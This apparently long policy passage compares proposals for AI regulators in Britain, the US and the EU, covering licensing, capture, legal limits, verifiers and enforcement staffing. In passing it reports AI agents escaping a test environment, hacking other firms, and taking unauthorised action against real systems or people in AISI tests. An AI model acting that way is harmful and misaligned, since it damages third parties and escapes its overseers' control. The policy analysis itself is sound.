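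Deciding which models a narrow regulator should cover is difficult. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that it might cover any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, while ControlAI would start at 10²⁵, a tenth as much. Either number will go out of date as developers learn to produce the same abilities with less computing. Some models also improve when they spend longer calculating an answer, and a threshold based on training does not count that computing. Ritchie and colleagues accept that the regulator would need other criteria, such as the number of users or tests for dangerous abilities. Even then, it could miss small, specialised models that help design viruses, for which they propose separate measures.

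Agents blur the boundary further, because a small company could build one on a model the regulator had already examined and give that model new and dangerous abilities. ControlAI would require a licence for applications built on licensed models, with automatic approval for those that did not significantly increase the model's abilities. This would close the gap, but it would also make the developer of a harmless invoice agent apply to a body meant for a handful of giant companies.

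### The proposals compared

American proposals vary even more than British ones. Lenhart and Ramzanali count over 20 papers, books, articles and bills on a "new digital regulator", but this includes analyses, so there are fewer separate proposals. Such an agency would cover the technology industry as well as AI, with a focus on competition, privacy, transparency and safety. They leave open, among other questions, whether it should license companies or test systems before release.

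The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go much further. According to *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In Britain, ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* contains a similar ban. A ban would still require a regulator, because somebody has to decide which systems count as superintelligent, probably before they are finished.

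Lord Holmes's bill is the mildest. It would create an AI Authority to coordinate the existing regulators, look for gaps and monitor risks to the whole system (Holmes, 2026, *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*).

| Proposal | Scope | Main powers | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ritchie and colleagues (UK) | Developers of the most advanced models | Enforce duties on safety, protection against theft, and transparency | An independent regulator, with AISI kept separate |
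| Holmes (UK) | All AI | Coordinate regulators, find gaps, monitor risks | A body created by statute |
| Mackenzie-Gray Scott (UK) | AI in the public sector | Block systems, enforce audits, authorise each use, oversee purchases | Independent of government and industry; answers to Parliament |
| ControlAI's licensing plan (UK) | Large training runs, large data centres, and applications of licensed models | License, prohibit, order shutdowns | Described as independent, but under the science ministry |
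| Sanders and Casar (US) | Superintelligence, its precursors and advanced AI development | Ban and pause, with a new department | A department would normally answer to the president |
| Sunstein (US) | AI, with the details left open | Anything from weak to extremely strong | Five members, whom the president could probably dismiss |
| Digital regulator (US) | AI and the wider technology industry | Competition, privacy, transparency and safety rules; licensing undecided | Undecided |

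The events of 2026 are a useful test of the British plans. Holmes's authority might have noticed beforehand that nobody had to report an escape from a test, but it would coordinate and monitor, and its role would not include halting anything. The Open Rights Group's watchdog would have had little to do with either event because it has a different purpose. Mackenzie-Gray Scott argues that a government should not be the only judge of its own AI systems, and that a single authority with experts from several disciplines would replace scrutiny now scattered across various laws and take pressure off the courts. Those are good reasons to have such a watchdog, but it would be a different body from a frontier regulator, with different skills.

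ControlAI's regulator would have had the most power in July. It would prohibit systems from escaping their test environments, and its board could order a shutdown. But it would also forbid using AI systems to improve other AI systems, which leading developers now do routinely. Anthropic's 14-day wait, for example, only postpones such use. ControlAI's plan would therefore halt part of today's frontier research as well as supervise it, and people who want supervision may not support stopping research.

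The duties that Ritchie and colleagues propose come closest to what the four claims support. They would apply both during a model's development and after its release, so they would cover a test like OpenAI's. They also set goals, such as not imposing intolerable risks, and let the company choose how to meet them. This makes the rules easier to keep up to date but harder to enforce, because the company and the regulator can disagree about what is intolerable. The plan mentions enforcement powers without specifying one to halt a model, so Parliament would have to add that explicitly.

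None of the British plans could simply have stopped a test at an American company. Ritchie and colleagues also warn that a developer might leave such a small market rather than meet new British requirements. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, used this argument in December against any national law. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, reports his warning that such a law could cut Britain off from the newest models.

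A licence that only Britain required might well drive AI companies away. Duties based on promises they have already made, and on rules they must follow in the much larger EU market, would give them little reason to leave. Even with such duties, a British regulator would probably be more useful for obtaining evidence and warning others than for halting a model in an American data centre.

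## What could go wrong with a specialist regulator, and what are the alternatives?

A regulator that supervised only frontier developers would depend on about half a dozen companies. These companies would hold most of the evidence, employ most of the experts and perhaps fund the regulator. Working closely with them would help it spot danger early, but it might also gradually adopt their views.

### Capture by the companies

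A specialist regulator could come to serve the companies it oversees, which economists call regulatory capture. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that this can happen without bribery. In a technical field, officials deal for years with the same industry experts, who know more than they do, and find it hard not to defer to them. AI is an extreme case because even the developers do not fully understand how their models work.

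In 2024 the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, examined the FDA as a possible model for regulating AI. The institute cites an estimate that fees from drug companies pay for 65% of the FDA's work. The FDA negotiates with the industry over how it will use the fees, for five years at a time, then reports back on its spending and whether it met its deadlines. It also meets the industry far more often than the public. In 2021 it approved Aduhelm, an expensive drug for Alzheimer's disease, although none of its outside advisers had judged the evidence sufficient. A congressional investigation later criticised how closely the agency had worked with the manufacturer.

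Yet the FDA is still a powerful regulator, which AI Now attributes to the rule that no company can market a new medicine without its approval. The FDA can also ban lawbreakers from the industry, sometimes permanently. Fines worry the largest technology companies much less. The FDA's record therefore supports requiring approval but funding the regulator differently, for example through a levy that the legislature sets by formula and companies cannot negotiate.

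A regulator's mandate can also bias it. Until 1975 the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors. Congress decided that the two jobs conflicted and gave licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A ministry that both promoted and regulated AI would have the same conflict.

Ball worries just as much about lobbies outside the AI industry. Doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies stand to lose work to AI, and a single regulator would give them one place to apply pressure. They might, for instance, ask for a rule that a licensed professional must check any AI output that competes with their work. This is a good reason to keep the regulator's remit narrow, because a body that could act only on hacking, weapons and loss of control could not make such a rule.

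Capture could still happen without a regulator. Developers helped to write the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models, and *Regulating AI Agents* reports concerns that several American companies had privileged access and too much influence over the final text.

### Too much caution

Regulators can also be too strict, because officials have a personal reason to refuse approval. They can be blamed if they approve a model that helps someone attack a power station. They are less likely to be blamed for delaying a model that would have sped up cancer research, because nobody can identify the patients who would have lived.

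The FDA has been both praised and attacked for its caution. In 1960 and 1961 one of its reviewers, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for more evidence about the sedative thalidomide. Her persistence spared most American families the birth defects that the drug caused in thousands of children elsewhere. In 1988, AIDS activists besieged the agency's headquarters because patients were dying while it reviewed new treatments. The agency later introduced a faster route to approval.

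Opponents of licensing cite nuclear power most often. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes two American approval stages, a construction permit and then an operating licence. The Shoreham plant on Long Island shows how expensive a late refusal can be. Its owner had largely finished it by the mid-1980s, but local authorities would not take part in an evacuation plan. By the time the Nuclear Regulatory Commission granted a full licence in 1989, the owner had agreed to close the plant, which had cost around $6 billion and never operated commercially.

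An AI regulator that decided only at release would create a similar problem. The company would already have paid for training, and officials would find it harder to refuse because that money would be wasted. Requiring approval before training avoids this, but officials then have to predict what the model will be able to do. The regulator could require approval at both stages and settle as much as possible at the first, such as how the company will protect the model's weights and which test results would rule out a release.

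It is hard to say how much licensing contributed to nuclear power's decline in the United States. Construction costs, interest rates, cheap gas and public fear also contributed, and some of the delay led to safer reactors.

Reviewing a new model before release means weighing harm against delay, as with the invoice agent's payments. Suppose the model would bring its users £200 million of benefit a month, so a three-month review costs £600 million. If one such model in 50 would do £100 billion of damage, and the review catches half of the dangerous ones, it prevents £1 billion of damage on average and is worth having. If only one model in 100 is that dangerous, the review prevents £500 million on average and costs more than it saves. These figures are made up, and nobody has reliable ones, so reasonable people can disagree about whether the same proposal is too cautious.

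Licensing also tends to protect established companies. A £10 million review would cost 0.1% of revenue for a company with revenue of £10 billion, but 20% for one with £50 million. Limiting licences to frontier models would spare small companies at first. However, Ball warns that today's frontier models will soon be ordinary, so a fixed threshold would gradually catch smaller developers. Ball would regulate companies instead of individual models.

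Open-weight developers cannot control other people's copies, so a licence that required them to monitor use or keep safeguards in place would amount to a ban on publishing weights. A ban might be right for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but the regulator should have to decide that openly, not impose it as a side effect of licence conditions. Ball notes that large technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors, which weakens the suspicion that they support licensing for that reason.

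### A gate that a government could misuse

A government that has sole control over authorising AI systems can deny authorisation to its critics. It could refuse to license a model until the developer changed the model's answers about an election or a war. Mark and Scher give the example of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which changes the subject when users ask about the Tiananmen Square protests.

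A board of commissioners offers limited protection in the United States. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Hanson said the president had given no cause.

Governments can misuse other powers too, as Anthropic's supporters believe happened with the export controls of June 2026. But a permanent licensing system would make misuse easier in one respect, because officials could delay a company's application instead of issuing a public order against it. A law could guard against this by listing the dangers officials may consider, barring them from considering a model's political views, and setting a deadline for each decision. The US Constitution may already require some of these protections.

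### What American law would allow

Mark and Scher, who favour restricting dangerous AI, conclude that a licensing system could survive in court, but only if Congress passes a new law. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the environmental agency could not push power companies away from coal without clear permission from Congress, because the question was so important to the economy. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it told courts to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous laws. A law that only told a regulator to "keep AI safe" would therefore invite years of litigation. The new law would have to state the regulator's powers clearly, such as the power to forbid a company to publish a model's weights.

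Free speech is a less certain obstacle. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software or a model's output counts as speech. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect a model's algorithms, and text that people produce with a model, but probably not the weights. If a court agreed that a licence restricted speech, the system would need four safeguards:

- clear standards for approval and refusal;
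- prompt decisions;
- review by a court;
- a burden on the government to justify each refusal.

The last safeguard, which would make the government justify each refusal, would reverse the usual default of an authorisation chokepoint. A company could demand its licence whenever officials lacked evidence of danger, even if nobody had shown that the model was safe. Courts would not require these safeguards if they saw the licence as a neutral rule about how companies may release models. But officials testing for dangerous knowledge would be judging what a model writes, so a court might decide that the tests regulate the content of speech. The government would then have to show that its rule was narrowly drawn and served a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think it could do so for instructions on making biological weapons, but that some judges might find the risk of losing control of AI too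 speculative.

Controlling the publication of AI research would be even harder, because the government would have to prove "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Mark and Scher found only one case in which a court applied this test to secret nuclear research. In that case, in 1979, a judge stopped a magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

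Speed is the most practical problem. The White House budget office can spend up to 90 days reviewing a proposed rule. The public then usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the budget office can take another 90 days to review the final version. Together, these steps can take 240 days, not counting the time needed to write the rule and answer the comments. An agency also needs approval to put the same questions to ten or more companies. Mark and Scher say this takes up to 208 days, but the steps they list, including the budget office's review, add up to 268. Done in sequence, the whole process could take up to 508 days, or almost 17 months. Open-weight models can catch up with a frontier model much faster than that.

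These delays apply to new general rules, not to individual decisions under existing rules. A regulator could therefore write one broad rule and apply it to each new model. Congress can also exempt the regulator from most of these steps, and agencies can skip public comment when they have good cause. According to a government survey that Mark and Scher cite, agencies issued about a third of federal rules without advance notice. But courts interpret "good cause" narrowly, and one judge blocked a pandemic mask rule partly for that reason, so an explicit exemption from Congress would be safer.

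### Sector regulators that coordinate

A new agency would overlap with existing ones. Suppose a medicines regulator has approved a tool that helps hospitals read scans, and an AI regulator then halts the model inside it. Even though both regulators have done their jobs, the hospital has to obey a body that knows little about scans. AI Now expects that creating an AI agency would mean moving some responsibilities from existing agencies or setting up formal cooperation between them.

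Britain's reliance on existing regulators mostly avoids this problem, because a company that sells one medical product deals mainly with one regulator. The arrangement works less well for AI agents that operate across industries. MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026) reports that in April the forum through which four of the regulators cooperate said agents were developing faster than existing oversight and making liability and consent less clear. Companies told the forum they wanted more coordination between regulators.

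Money is another weakness. The Tony Blair Institute reported in 2024 that the government had set aside £10 million to build up regulators' AI skills, compared with £400 million until the end of the decade for AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute. Split equally among the 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI, £10 million comes to about £770,000 each, enough to employ only a few specialists for a year or two. Some uses of AI, such as educational software, have no regulator. More money and a stronger forum would help with all these problems, but would not give anyone the power to inspect or halt a general-purpose model.

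### A technical institute without powers

The Tony Blair Institute and the experts it consulted wanted AISI to be independent by law but not to regulate, because they feared it would lose companies' trust if it did. AISI would develop tests and share its findings, and regulators would use the results to enforce the rules.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that AISI recorded 19 cases in ten test runs in which agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. These findings are important, but the incidents also show that a public testing body can itself cause harm. Such a body needs its own overrides, and somebody outside it should check them.

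Schwab and colleagues studied 20 jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, including the EU, and found that almost every body that evaluates models lacks the power to act on its findings. Outside the EU, none of the 20 legally obliges a developer to have its model evaluated. An institute without the power to act on a bad result can only warn a company, a minister or the public, and rely on one of them to respond.

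Ministers can also easily change an institute that exists only by their decision. In early 2025 they renamed AISI, replacing "Safety" with "Security", and narrowed its focus. The Tony Blair Institute says the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, another British body, lost influence because it never gained its planned independence.

### Private verifiers with a state licence

Ball proposes that a government commission license several private organisations, called verifiers, to write safety standards and audit AI developers once a year. Developers could choose whether to join and which verifier to use. In return for joining, a developer would normally be protected from lawsuits by people harmed when someone misused its models. It would lose this protection if it was reckless or deceitful, or if its verifier withdrew its certificate. Ball expects competing verifiers to adopt new technology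 faster than a government agency would and to try different methods. Ball also thinks private money could fund them amply, whereas Congress might underfund a regulator. When making this proposal, Ball was a fellow of Fathom, which promotes this approach.

Developers might choose the most lenient verifier. To prevent this, the commission could revoke a negligent verifier's licence, which would immediately end the legal protection of every developer that verifier had certified. That gives developers a reason to avoid a lax verifier, but the threat may not be credible. If three of the largest AI companies used the same verifier, revoking its licence would expose all three to lawsuits, and the commission would come under great pressure not to do it.

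American states have started to adopt versions of the idea. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes the main laws. California will approve verifiers but will not make developers use them. Connecticut is running a pilot with up to five verifiers. Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit for catastrophic risks every year from 2028. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require one every six months.

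Kalkar and colleagues support independent verification but doubt that current verification is independent. Developers mostly decide who tests their models, what the testers can see and what they may publish, and some have given testers very little time. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to that of employees, but disputes over publishing the findings have already begun. Kalkar and colleagues want to separate evaluators from the companies that pay them, for instance by collecting the money in a common fund.

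They also argue that a finding should apply only to the version that the verifier examined. According to Ball, developers update some models almost every week, so an annual audit of such a model would cover about one version in fifty. A verifier would have to monitor the company continuously, or the law would have to define which changes are large enough to need a new check.

This system would have done little to stop the attack on Hugging Face. Ball's legal protection does not cover harm from a company's own internal use of a model, so OpenAI could still have been sued, and that risk is a useful incentive to be careful. But a private verifier can only withdraw a certificate, and has no power to order a company, a cloud host or a network to halt anything that day.

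### Europe's divided enforcement

In the EU, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities supervise most high-risk systems. If one company makes both the model and the system built on it, the AI Office supervises both. But *The AI Act's enforcement gap* (Króliński, 2026) reports that responsibility is divided if a French company builds a high-risk agent on an American model, and that France plans to involve 14 separate bodies.

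The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests three weeks after its powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reported that the Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other firms. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act applies to companies that put models on the EU market, and OpenAI was running its agents in an internal test, using a model it had not released.

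The AI Office cannot rely on hearing about such incidents promptly. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the July attack from a company's blog post (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai).

A specialist regulator could also have too few staff. *Regulating AI Agents* reports that the AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, but many of them work on promoting AI or other matters. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code wanted 100 people in the office's safety unit. A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommends having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030 (cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office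 Actually Have?*).

Pay makes these posts hard to fill. The table shows base pay for senior technical jobs, as *Regulating AI Agents* compares it.

| Employer | Base pay in US dollars |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–$109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000–$175,000 |
| METR, a non-profit evaluator | $200,000–$340,000 |
| Large AI companies' European offices | $241,000–$422,000, and sometimes over $724,000 |

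No government can match AI companies' salaries, but AISI pays far more than the AI Office, so low pay is partly a choice. The AI Office has to follow the Commission's pay scales and slow hiring rules, and is under pressure to balance recruitment between member states.

The EU has override powers over AI but requires almost no prior authorisation. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) notes that the Commission can evaluate a model before its release, but the developer does not need approval to release it. Companies also decide for themselves whether a system counts as high-risk, which is often unclear. In a study of 106 uses of AI, experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40%. The Commission can fine a company that refuses to cooperate, but it relies on national authorities if physical force is needed, for example to enter a building.

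Some national authorities are not ready to help. According to Gao, by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission whom to contact about enforcing the Act.

### Poland's single authority

Poland is trying something close to a specialist regulator within this system. Its government plans a new Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence (KRiBSI) to enforce the Act's rules on AI systems. Króliński reports that Lithuania, the only other member state with a single authority, gave the job to an existing body. Poland's reasons were mostly practical, since AI specialists are scarce and the government did not want its own agencies to compete for them.

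KRiBSI's board would include representatives of the competition, financial, broadcasting and telecoms regulators to make up for its lack of industry knowledge. This is a sensible way to handle overlap, because the financial regulator would hear about a planned order against a bank's AI system before KRiBSI issued it. But Króliński's list omits medicine and education, where AI can do serious harm. Board members might also defend their own agencies' territory, and a full board would be too slow for an emergency.

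KRiBSI has already lost some of its independence. Earlier drafts gave it a separate office with its own legal status, but the finance ministry objected to the cost. Under the draft of February 2026, its staff, budget and equipment would belong to the Ministry of Digital Affairs, whose policies it is supposed to oversee independently. A minister who disliked its decisions could weaken it without overruling it, by leaving its vacancies unfilled. The bill had not reached the Polish parliament by March, so nobody yet knows how well KRiBSI would work.

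The EU could solve part of its problem by creating a separate AI agency, as it did for aviation safety. An agency could set its own pay, hire for a single purpose and keep some distance from the Commission's industrial policy. But EU case law limits how much discretion an agency can have, so the Commission might have to keep the final say over withdrawing a model. The Polish example suggests that an agency would need a protected budget as well as legal independence.

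### The five arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Expertise | Speed | Independence | Coverage of general-purpose models | Gates and stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist AI regulator | Deep on models, weak on industries | Fast under existing rules; slow to make new ones in the US | Possible in Britain, weak in the US; capture is a risk in both | Full, if companies are within its reach | Both, if the law clearly allows them |
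| Coordinated sector regulators | Strong on uses, thin on models | Fast in one sector, slow across several | Mostly established | Only through particular uses | Within their own sectors |
| Technical institute | Strong on testing | Quick to test, if companies give access | Depends on ministers and on companies' goodwill | Good, but voluntary | Neither |
| Licensed private verifiers | Potentially strong, if well funded | Quick to set up; audits are occasional | Weak while developers choose and pay them | Depends on whether the law makes audits compulsory | Can refuse or withdraw a certificate |
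| EU division | Growing, but few technical staff | Requests within weeks; national authorities are late | The AI Office belongs to the Commission | Full on paper, disputed for internal tests | Can restrict or recall a model, but does not approve releases |

Governments can combine these arrangements. Private verifiers could carry out routine audits, a technical institute could design the tests, and a small regulator could use the results to decide on licences and stop orders. The regulator would cost little to run, and the institute's findings could have legal consequences. Sector regulators would continue to oversee hiring tools, scanners and credit scores.

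Even with this combination, developers could capture the regulator by controlling its evidence. If it relied entirely on reports from verifiers the developers had chosen, it might see only what they wanted it to see, whatever its legal powers. Boeing's influence over simulator tests of the 737 MAX shows that this can happen even to a long-established agency. The regulator should therefore assign the verifiers itself and repeat some of their tests without warning. It would need its own technical staff to do this, though far fewer than if it did all the testing.
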